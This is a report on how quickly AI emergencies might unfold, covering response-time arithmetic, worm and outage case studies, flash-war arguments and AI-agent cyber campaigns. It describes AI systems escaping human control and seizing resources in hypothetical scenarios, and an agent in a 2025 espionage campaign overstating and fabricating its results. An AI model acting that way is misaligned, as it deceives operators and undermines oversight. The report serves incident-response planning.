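# How fast AI emergencies would unfold: minutes, days or months

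## What the disagreement is about and how to measure speed

An AI emergency is an urgent, fast-moving threat from an AI system, or from people using one, that calls for immediate action by one or more governments. It might be an attack on computer networks by AI agents (models that take actions in software step by step, with little or no human direction), the theft of a dangerous model, or a disease outbreak that someone started with a model's help. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. On that scale, an emergency sits between an incident, which stays limited and recoverable, and a crisis, which does large-scale harm and often crosses borders.

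Governments preparing for AI emergencies need to know how much time they will have to respond. Only automatic safeguards can stop an emergency that is over in minutes, and officials will learn of it afterwards. If it builds over weeks, people have time to investigate, confer and negotiate. Both expectations appear in published writing, more often as assumptions than as results.

### The two positions

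Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, presents the fast view through a scenario. China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced AI system that has recently begun to behave strangely. The system is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked with critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have "only minutes" to avert a catastrophe. Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, uses the scenario to argue for a hotline and offers no calculation to support the estimate of minutes.

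Writers on crisis preparedness similarly contrast industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI malfunctions, which could spread through connected networks in minutes. Gomez and colleagues call the problem a temporal mismatch. They argue that harmful content can pass between AI agents very quickly, while coordination across borders takes hours to days, so containment would have to rely on automatic mechanisms set up beforehand.

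The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects loss of control to unfold more slowly. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people can bring it back only at great cost or not at all. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) judge that this will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. Their warning scale runs from level 0, normal operation, through level 2, isolated incidents in everyday use, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

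They drew on four closed-door discussions among AI companies, researchers and policy experts, on follow-up interviews and on two crisis exercises, so the claim is expert judgement that nobody has measured. They also set aside artificial general intelligence, which is arguably closer to the system in Ruhl's scenario than today's models are. They retell two stories by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a slow one in which people might gradually lose the ability to compete with manipulative systems and a sudden one in which systems that seek influence might cause an abrupt breakdown.

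The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they time different stages of an emergency. Ruhl counts minutes from when China picks up the telephone. By then the AI system has already been trading on stock markets and probing infrastructure, presumably for longer than minutes, and somebody has noticed. The institute is timing the build-up before that call. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that organisations may lose meaningful control before they recognise the warning signs, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on such signs describes the most dangerous scenario as a loss so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. An event like that could build for months and still leave only minutes for the telephone call.

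Abrupt events can also be steps in a slow process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies the same warning method to several incidents from mid-2026, in which AI models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation.

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "loss of control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found that even the two with the broadest expert backing, in the International AI Safety Report and in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, differ on the outcomes they cover and on the expected timelines. The Safety Report's definition describes outcomes with no clear path to regaining control, while the Code's may allow for recovery. The paper then placed twelve published scenarios on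 two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This helps clarify what counts as loss of control, but neither axis measures speed, so a scenario that ranks at the top of both could take an afternoon or a decade.

### Onset, escalation, irreversibility and detection

Four measures keep the different clocks apart:

- Onset is the time from the triggering event to the first harmful effect.
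- Escalation is how fast the harm, or the number of systems or people affected, grows after onset.
- The point of irreversibility is the moment after which the available means can no longer undo the event or contain it.
- Detection lag is the time from onset until someone able to act recognises what is happening.

One event can be fast on some of these and slow on others. Suppose a chain of 200 hospitals uses an AI agent to manage its backups, and the agent receives a faulty update at 9:00 a.m. It writes its first unusable backup a minute later, and by 9:10 it is writing them at all 200 hospitals. Technicians find the fault only after 35 days, because nobody opens a backup unless something else has failed. The hospitals delete backups after 30 days, so by then the usable ones are gone.

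Onset took one minute and escalation about ten, but for 30 days a technician could have fixed everything in an afternoon. People will call this an emergency of minutes or of a month depending on whether they measure how fast it spread or how long it could still be repaired.

Real attacks on computer networks differ in the same way. In the SolarWinds campaign, Gomez and colleagues recount, attackers kept their access for about fourteen months before being discovered, and the software updates they had tampered with reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The NotPetya attack spread across shared infrastructure almost at once, leaving no time for detection. Security teams already measure some of these intervals. "Breakout time" is the time between the first break-in and the first move deeper into the network, and "mean time to detect" is the average delay before detection.

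### Doubling times

For anything that copies itself or recruits others, such as a computer worm or a disease, the simplest model of escalation is exponential growth:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the number of affected systems or people at the start, N(t) is the number after a time t, and T is the doubling time. Twenty doublings multiply the starting number by 1,048,576, so growth from one to a million takes about 20 doublings whatever T is. That growth takes about a day if T is 72 minutes, and about 20 months if T is one month.

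| Doubling time | Time from one to a million | Time left when the count reaches 1,000 | Growth during a three-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 hours | 10 hours | The count passed a million on the first day |
| 3 days | 60 days | 30 days | Twofold |
| 1 month | 20 months | 10 months | About 7% |

When the count reaches 1,000, half the time to a million has passed, but the count is only 0.1% of a million. Early numbers therefore look harmless for a long while. The last column matters more to a government. Three days of consultation make almost no difference when the doubling time is a month but are far too long when it is an hour, so a response time means little unless it is compared with T.

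Real growth slows down. A worm that has infected most of the vulnerable machines keeps attacking machines it already controls. Copies of an AI model need chips, which somebody has to pay for. People install patches, disconnect machines or, in an epidemic, stay at home. A common correction multiplies the growth rate by (1 − N/K), where N is the current number of infections or copies and K is the largest number that the targets or resources can support. The rate falls to half its early value when N reaches half of K, and growth stops near K. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a related measure from epidemiology, the effective reproduction number, which is how many new infections each case causes on average, given immunity, changed behaviour and countermeasures. When it is below one, the outbreak shrinks.

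How much this slowdown helps depends on K. If a worm can reach ten million machines and serious damage begins at a million, the slowdown comes too late to matter. Gomez and colleagues cite work by Gu and others (2024) in which a single manipulated image could compromise up to a million AI agents, each passing it to its neighbours. The time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, which matches the formula, with no sign of a ceiling before a million. The doubling time can also shrink as growth proceeds, as it would if AI research sped itself up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classes such "takeoffs" as slow, moderate or fast according to how long they would last.

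### When a response still helps

Response time is the time needed to detect, notify, decide and act, added together. A response helps if this sum is smaller than the time that remains before the point of irreversibility:

detection + notification + decision + action < time until irreversibility

Both sides are measured from onset. In the hospital example, the right-hand side is 30 days and detection alone takes 35, so the response fails, although the repair would take only an afternoon. With the same agent, fault and speed of spread, if the technicians test one backup from each hospital every week, detection takes at most seven days and they have about three weeks to spare.

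Some events become irreversible before they do any harm. Someone who copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, can run the model from then on, and the first misuse may follow months later. The speed of such events has to be measured from the trigger rather than from the first harm. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reporting rules. A duty to report that begins only with confirmed harm starts too late in these cases, because the developer sees the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards. They would escalate immediately, without waiting for proof of harm, in cases of weight theft, expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that evade their developer's control.

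Existing plans cover some stages of the response better than others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches classes of incident with proportionate responses, which speeds up decision and action, but it leaves out detection, verification and the need for international coordination. Detection may take most of the time. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, officials have to argue about one during the emergency. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects that improvising entirely would take too long in an AI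 crisis, and recommends that governments keep ready-made tools for particular situations.

Public records of AI incidents appear too slowly to help with fast events. Gomez and colleagues report that the automated monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, processes an event one to four days after first registering it. Most entries in the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, appear weeks or months after the incident.

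### Four layers of irreversibility

So far this report has treated the point of irreversibility as a single moment. In practice, people may be able to stop an event but not repair the damage, so Gomez and colleagues split irreversibility into four layers when writing criteria for when a country should take an AI incident to other governments.

| Layer | What people must be able to do | When they can judge whether it is possible |
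|---|---|---|
| Process containment | Halt the process that does the harm | Within hours |
| Control restoration | Direct, modify or shut down the system again | Days to weeks |
| Technical restoration | Recover the earlier state of model weights, training data and systems | Weeks to months |
| Societal restoration | Recover public trust, market structure or democratic processes | Perhaps not for years |

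Each layer depends on the one above it in the table. The framework gives each layer a number D between 0 and 1, which is the share of the change that nobody can reverse. If the responsible people have lost control for good, D is 1 for control and for both kinds of restoration. The layers can also take different amounts of time. If training data is poisoned, an operator can block the bad source immediately, but the model keeps the damage until someone retrains it, and the public may go on distrusting what AI systems tell them long after that.

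The times in the table are for judging and don't measure how soon the chance of recovery passes. A system could slip out of control permanently within an hour, while its owners might need weeks to be sure that it had. Gomez and colleagues therefore triage on the worst value of D consistent with the first reports and revise it later. They take this reasoning from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has value in itself while the consequences of an irreversible step remain uncertain. This approach produces false alarms, and a government that escalates every unclear report may find that other governments stop responding quickly.

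### Harms with no starting date

Gomez and colleagues arranged their eight criteria as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it spreads across borders and whether any of it is permanent. The flowchart leads to escalation to other governments, a lesser alert or no action. They then applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents and varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see where the result changed.

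Five of the ten cases were classed as escalations, two as alerts and three as no action. An espionage campaign that used an AI agent against several countries was classed as an escalation. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, was classed as an alert. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, but they disclosed the fault responsibly and little harm followed. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was classed as no action because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

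Speed has only a small place in the chart. The rate of spread is one input to the question about borders, but detection lag is left out because it is treated as a property of the monitoring, not of the incident. Leaving it out is defensible for classifying incidents, but for judging whether anyone can respond in time, it omits the longest delay in the hospital example.

The chart worked worst on psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No event triggered this harm, and it has no start or end date. The chart rates severity up to five, and a harm is escalated if it reaches four in any one category. The upper levels describe tangible outcomes, unlike distress and dependence. The harm scored three in several categories, but the chart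 has no way to combine those scores.

The incident did escalate in the end, but only through the question about borders, since people use the chatbots worldwide. The answer to that question will be the same every day, so governments would have to either treat the harm as a permanent emergency, which makes escalation meaningless, or get used to it and miss any deterioration. The procedure is meant for sorting events, and it has trouble with a condition that didn't begin on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might score the ten incidents differently, but this problem does not depend on the scores.

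One proposal borrows from how financial regulators handle fraud. Banks lose money to fraud all the time, and the regulator reacts when losses rise beyond an agreed tolerance. For AI harms, the trigger would be a spike above a baseline or a sustained rise. No common baseline exists yet, and developers hold most of the data needed to set one.

The response-time test has the same problem, because detection lag cannot be measured without a starting point. If there is a baseline, the lag can be counted from when the measured rate leaves its normal range. Measuring the gradual loss of control that the Institute for Security and Technology expects would also require a baseline, such as a regular count of the decisions that people have handed over to AI systems and can no longer easily take back.

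## Software failures that spread in minutes

Researchers can date the start of some software failures to within minutes, unlike distress among chatbot users, which has no starting date. These failures are the best evidence that an emergency can unfold faster than people can respond, and none of them required AI. Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage began when the security company sent its customers a faulty update.

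### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher.

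Slammer spread this fast because it didn't wait for replies. A single 404-byte packet could take over a machine, which then sent the same packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. The Code Red worm of 2001 had to open a connection to each address before sending its code, which meant waiting for a reply or a time-out. Its population doubled about every 37 minutes, roughly 260 times more slowly than Slammer's.

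Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same doubling time for Slammer. Early on, each infected machine probed about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, so if 75,000 machines were vulnerable, one probe in 57,000 reached a vulnerable one. Each copy therefore took about 14 seconds to make another, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 10 seconds. If 87,000 machines were vulnerable, the doubling time would be 8.5 seconds.

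Growth slowed partly because the worm ran out of targets, which the factor (1 − N/K) represents. This effect alone would have made little difference, because a worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 8.5 seconds would still reach 90% of 75,000 machines in under three minutes.

Slammer also ran out of bandwidth. At the early rate, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million probes a second. But the copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had collapsed under the load, so the actual total levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes, before anyone had acted against the worm.

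Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the conditions for blocking as ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered entrance for network traffic) that few critical services needed. The blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine had been infected long before it began. Administrators could have prevented infection by installing a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier, in July 2002, but once the worm started spreading they had less than ten minutes to respond.

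The ten-minute figure may leave out a slow start. In a message to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, David Moore explained that the team counted from the point when the worm had infected a well-connected machine or several poorly connected ones. If its author released it on a home connection, it could have needed up to an hour to find the next machine to infect. The extra hour would hardly have helped defenders, because a few slow machines probing at random produce less traffic than routine daily scanning.

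Slammer carried no destructive code, but it led to cancelled flights, took down some of Bank of America's cash machines and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, mostly by flooding networks. The flooding also exposed the attack. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

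A worm could spread even faster than Slammer. Granneman, in *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a 2004 paper by several of the same researchers, who simulated a version that starts with a list of every vulnerable machine. It reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Even if that figure isn't exact, the remaining delay is mostly the time packets take to cross the internet. But the attacker would have to compile the list first, which takes far longer than the spread itself and might attract attention.

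### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, spread more slowly than Slammer. It was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, using an attack tool allegedly leaked from the US National Security Agency. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* puts the rate at tens of thousands of machines an hour, so WannaCry took hours to infect as many machines as Slammer did in ten minutes.

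Researchers could follow the spread because WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address before encrypting anything. If it got an answer, it shut down instead of carrying on. Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, reports that requests for this address first appeared at 07:24 UTC and peaked nearly ten hours later. Hospitals in England were reporting problems by late morning, according to WEIS Radio's *A timeline of the WannaCry cyberattack*.

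Nobody had registered the address. A British researcher who worked under the name MalwareTech ran a sample of the worm, saw the request and registered the address straight away. The title of his *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) suggests that he did not yet know this would stop the worm. Most accounts put the registration at 15:03 UTC, about seven hours and forty minutes after the first request.

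Requests continued to rise for about two more hours, but the later ones came from machines whose files were not encrypted. The worm still broke into these machines and only the ransomware failed to run, as the security company Kryptos Logic stresses in *WannaCry* (2017). The company counted 16 million averted ransoms in two weeks. The registration did not help anyone whose files had already been encrypted.

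Noticing the attack and getting a sample took almost all of the response time. Deciding and acting took very little, since one person could register a web address without asking anybody. Chatham House similarly concludes from WannaCry that direct channels between technical experts can work outside the constraints of ordinary diplomacy. But the researcher was also lucky that the worm's creators had built in a switch that a stranger could operate. By the weekend, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, was passing on reports of new versions with slightly different switches.

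NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, so it entered their networks as trusted software. It then spread between machines using the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and, more importantly, passwords it collected along the way. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose them, because one unpatched machine might hold an administrator's password for the rest.

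No published growth curve for NotPetya is as good as Slammer's, but Gomez and colleagues judge that the malware left no time for detection. To recover, Maersk, a shipping company with an office in Ukraine, reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to its chairman, who considered this remarkably fast.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The widest of these failures involved no attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a small, faulty update to the data its software uses to detect threats. Computers that received it crashed, and most crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines.

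That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, more than ten times Slammer's average over its first ten minutes. No machine infected another, so the outage had no doubling time and the exponential formula does not apply. A central distributor can reach every online customer as soon as it releases a file, limited only by how quickly their computers download it.

CrowdStrike also controlled the source of the faulty file, whereas no defender against Slammer controlled the source of the worm. Withdrawing the file protected every machine that had not yet downloaded it. The others could not stay running long enough to download a corrected version, so technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. By 25 July, six days after the faulty update, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were working again.

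Spread and repair were on completely different timescales in most of these cases:

| Event | Spread | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes | A restart to clear the worm from memory, then a patch |
| WannaCry | Tens of thousands of machines an hour | Restoring encrypted files from backups, where these existed |
| NotPetya | Too fast to detect within shared networks | Ten days at Maersk |
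| CrowdStrike | Up to 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | Six days for about 97% of installations |

Repair time is independent of the speed of spread because it depends on what the failure did to each machine rather than how it got there. A restart removed Slammer, the fastest of the worms, while NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their systems. Governments could not influence the spread of any of the four failures, but repair after NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage lasted long enough for officials to help set priorities, share instructions and discuss with each other who was responsible.

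### What makes spread in minutes possible

All four failures needed many machines with the same weakness. Slammer and WannaCry spread through unpatched flaws, NotPetya spread through an unpatched flaw and shared passwords, and the CrowdStrike failure hit machines running the same trusted program. The number of vulnerable machines doesn't have to be huge. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm able to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour, so even obscure software is worth attacking. An intruder who goes after chosen targets has a harder job because each network is different and needs its own way in.

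The failure also has to travel by itself over connections that are already open. Slammer's packets went straight to any exposed database, and CrowdStrike's customers had set up their computers to accept its updates. Differences in how machines connect can greatly change the speed. They made Slammer spread much faster than Code Red, even though both worms picked targets at random.

Finally, no one had to approve anything before the failure reached the next machine. An ordinary email virus spreads only when someone opens an attachment, which can take hours or days. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but the faulty file was a type of update that went to everyone at once. The company later promised to release such files in stages, so that a fault would show up on a small group of machines before it reached the rest.

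AI systems could meet all of these conditions. Many companies build on the same few models, and a provider can change a model for all of them at once. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) includes a crisis scenario in which the major AI providers fail simultaneously, disabling banks, hospitals and food distribution. This would be closer to the CrowdStrike outage than to a worm. If a single provider caused the failure and could still reach its customers, the provider might stop the spread fairly quickly, but the customers' recovery would depend on what the model had done in the meantime.

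Putting people back into such a system helps only if they can understand what is happening. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to automated systems. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next with no slack in between. Even experts who are already at their posts, with an alarm in front of them, can take minutes or hours to find the fault. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange readings, although the crew had heard a bang.

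### The flash-war argument

Scharre's best-known use of this reasoning is *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), which applies it to war. He starts with stock markets, where trading algorithms react to each other in microseconds and have caused "flash crashes" such as the sudden fall in US share prices in May 2010. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when a price moves too quickly. Armies are automating too, because the side that reacts faster has an advantage. If two states' automated forces met, they could react to each other until a small clash became a "flash war", and no regulator could suspend it.

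He repeats the argument in a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and says more about why militaries might accept the risk. An army that prefers human decisions may have to give them up if its opponent's machines decide faster, even if they decide less well. He expects it to take time, possibly several decades, before fighting moves too fast for humans to control. Today this kind of automation is mostly confined to air and missile defence, such as warships that can be set to shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

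Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a recent version of this argument that focuses on nuclear weapons. He argues that the fear of speed can itself be dangerous. A government that expects to lose a conventional war before it has time to think might allow commanders to launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Either policy would make nuclear war more likely, even if no machine escalated a conflict. This claim is weaker than Scharre's and easier to believe, since it depends only on leaders being anxious.

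The flash war itself presupposes a good deal more:

- Both sides have let machines decide when to attack, well beyond the close defence of a ship or a base.
- Their rules feed each other, so that each automatic response provokes a larger one.
- The weapons can act about as fast as the software decides. This is plausible for cyberattacks or for drones already facing each other, but a missile from another continent still needs around half an hour.
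- Neither side can halt its own forces in time, or dares to do so alone.
- The damage done in the first minutes is enough to commit leaders who would otherwise have stopped.

No recorded event meets all of these conditions. The closest cases involve automation on only one side. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. An automatic system could have turned that error into a catastrophe, but Petrov stopped it, and no American forces were reacting to it.

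During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March it misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, and the human operator approved the shot. After that, crews kept their systems on standby. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a missile, and its operator switched the system to "ready" without realising that it would then fire automatically. It destroyed an American F/A-18. The two accidents killed three people within moments, and neither led to a wider exchange of fire.

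According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war with Iran by 9 April 2026, including about 1,000 on the first day. It used an AI system designed to reduce targeting decisions from days to seconds. This supports one part of the argument about flash wars, that militaries face pressure to decide faster. A flash war would also require an opponent whose machines responded as quickly.

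The main reply is that states can keep people involved in military decisions and have strong reasons to do so. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options, especially with nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Unlike the victims of a computer worm, who never chose how they were connected to it, an army chooses how much to automate and can build in a delay.

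That reply is strongest for nuclear weapons. For conventional forces, Scharre notes that American officers often speak of keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* expresses doubt that existing rules on human judgement deal adequately with rapid escalation. The Tornado case also shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard. The operator had to approve the shot and did so because he trusted the machine's identification. A pledge to involve a person does not ensure that the person will have the time, information and confidence to refuse.

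Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to know how AI will affect nuclear stability. He expects the effect to depend on how confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. States that fear losing their weapons in a first strike may risk handing decisions to machines, which more confident states have little reason to do. Better software could also give leaders more time to decide after a missile warning, when they now have only minutes, if it reliably recognised launches or false alarms sooner.

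## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

Spies, unlike worms, have to learn who owns a machine and what it holds. In 2025 a group of them gave most of that work to an AI agent. The main account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) by Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic found that the group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies in several countries. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

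### What happened and when

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group breached a handful of them. The company estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They chose the target, approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, approved the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and decided at the end which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, get in and look around, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on the same sequence. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database's contents, and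 the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before mid-September 2025 (exact date not public) | The group chooses targets and sets Claude to work on them |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects suspicious activity |
| The following ten days | Anthropic maps the operation, bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
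| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes the case |
| 14 November 2025 | Anthropic corrects its figure for the rate of requests |

Anthropic has not published a start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. It probably took at least several days, because Claude kept track of its work across sessions spanning that long, and Anthropic writes that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic did. Anthropic told some authorities before the public, but it does not name them or give the date.

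On 14 November, Anthropic corrected its figure for the AI agent's request rate. It had first reported a peak of thousands of requests per second, comparable to the 4,000 probes a second sent by a machine infected with Slammer. The corrected figure is thousands of requests in total, often several per second. No human hacker could keep up with that, but it is about a thousand times slower than the original claim.

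All of these figures come from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but not what it did with other tools or by hand.

### Why a targeted campaign is slower than a worm

Unlike Slammer, which sent the same packet to every address, GTG-1002 had to start again with each organisation, because knowing one company's network helps little inside another's. At some targets, Claude catalogued hundreds of services before anyone could tell which ones were important.

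Most of the attempts failed. If "a handful" means five, one in six succeeded. Slammer's success rate was far lower, about one probe in 57,000, but a failed probe took it only a quarter of a millisecond, while a failed attempt on a company can take an agent hours.

A company whose data has been stolen also doesn't go on to attack others, as a machine infected with a worm does, so the number of victims grows with the attackers' effort and has no doubling time. Attackers can easily add effort by running more copies of the agent in parallel, as GTG-1002 did, but people still have to make the decisions. If all 30 targets had reached every decision point, the operators would have faced 120 to 180 decisions, which would have taken 4 to 60 hours at two to twenty minutes each. For 3,000 targets, the decisions would take 400 to 6,000 hours, so a small team would have to let the agent make more of them.

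Once inside, the spies still had to find the few secret and useful entries in stolen databases that could hold millions. Claude did much of this sorting too.

For a victim, the theft becomes irreversible when the data leaves the network, because the victim cannot get the stolen copy back. In the two examples, breaking in and extracting data took a total of three to ten hours of agent work, not counting movement between systems or waiting. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, at least 24 times as long. A warning could still help organisations that GTG-1002 had not yet entered. The group also appears to have passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, so a warning could help victims shut out intruders who meant to stay.

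### Which stages AI shortens

The agent saved the most time on work that involved a lot of reading and trial and error. It mapped networks, tested stolen passwords on one system after another and sorted data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept detailed notes, so an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague without reconstructing what had happened.

The AI agent saved much less time at the beginning and end of the campaign. Before the first attack could start, people had to pick the targets and build the software that directed the agents. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated them and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. These errors created extra work, and Anthropic considers them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

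Removing human approval could have sped up the campaign mostly by avoiding waits on nights and weekends. Operators account for only 4 or 5% of the combined working time in the two examples, so removing them would save a few minutes of work. But an agent that finishes at midnight and needs a decision may stand idle until someone arrives in the morning, and Anthropic's figures do not include such pauses.

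Spies also don't always want to be fast, because much of the value of espionage comes from staying inside a network unnoticed, as the SolarWinds attackers did for about fourteen months. An agent that sends several requests a second for long periods is conspicuous, at least to the company that runs it. The speed that helped GTG-1002 work on 30 targets at once may also have led Anthropic to notice sooner.

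### Criminal intrusions with AI

A campaign against Mexican government agencies moved at a similar pace with far fewer people behind it. The security company Gambit Security found that the attacks ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reached nine agencies. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* follows Gambit in attributing them to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes them to a small group. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

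The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers, outpacing human security teams. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker greatly shortened the time between first access and full control of a system by combining AI with manual work.

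Even so, the campaign took about seven weeks to reach nine agencies, or one every five or six days. Individual steps may have been too fast for a security team to interrupt, but there was plenty of time to notice the campaign, and apparently nobody did. Check Point reports that researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit published its first account on 24 February 2026, after the campaign had ended. The long delay in detection therefore probably explains more of the damage than the agent's speed does.

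British officials reacted much faster to an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) dates the detection to the night of Thursday, 26 November 2026. The department took services offline on Friday and confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate. On Monday the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*.

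Containment began within about a day, but the government took four days to say publicly that AI had played a role. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the attribution is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has named neither the attackers nor the tools. The delay would matter under rules like those of Gomez and colleagues, which include a check on whether AI was a cause before an incident goes to other governments. The main public evidence of AI here was the attack's speed, which a skilled team with ordinary automation might also achieve.

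The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC believes these attacks exploited known kinds of weakness and gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

### From first access to the next machine

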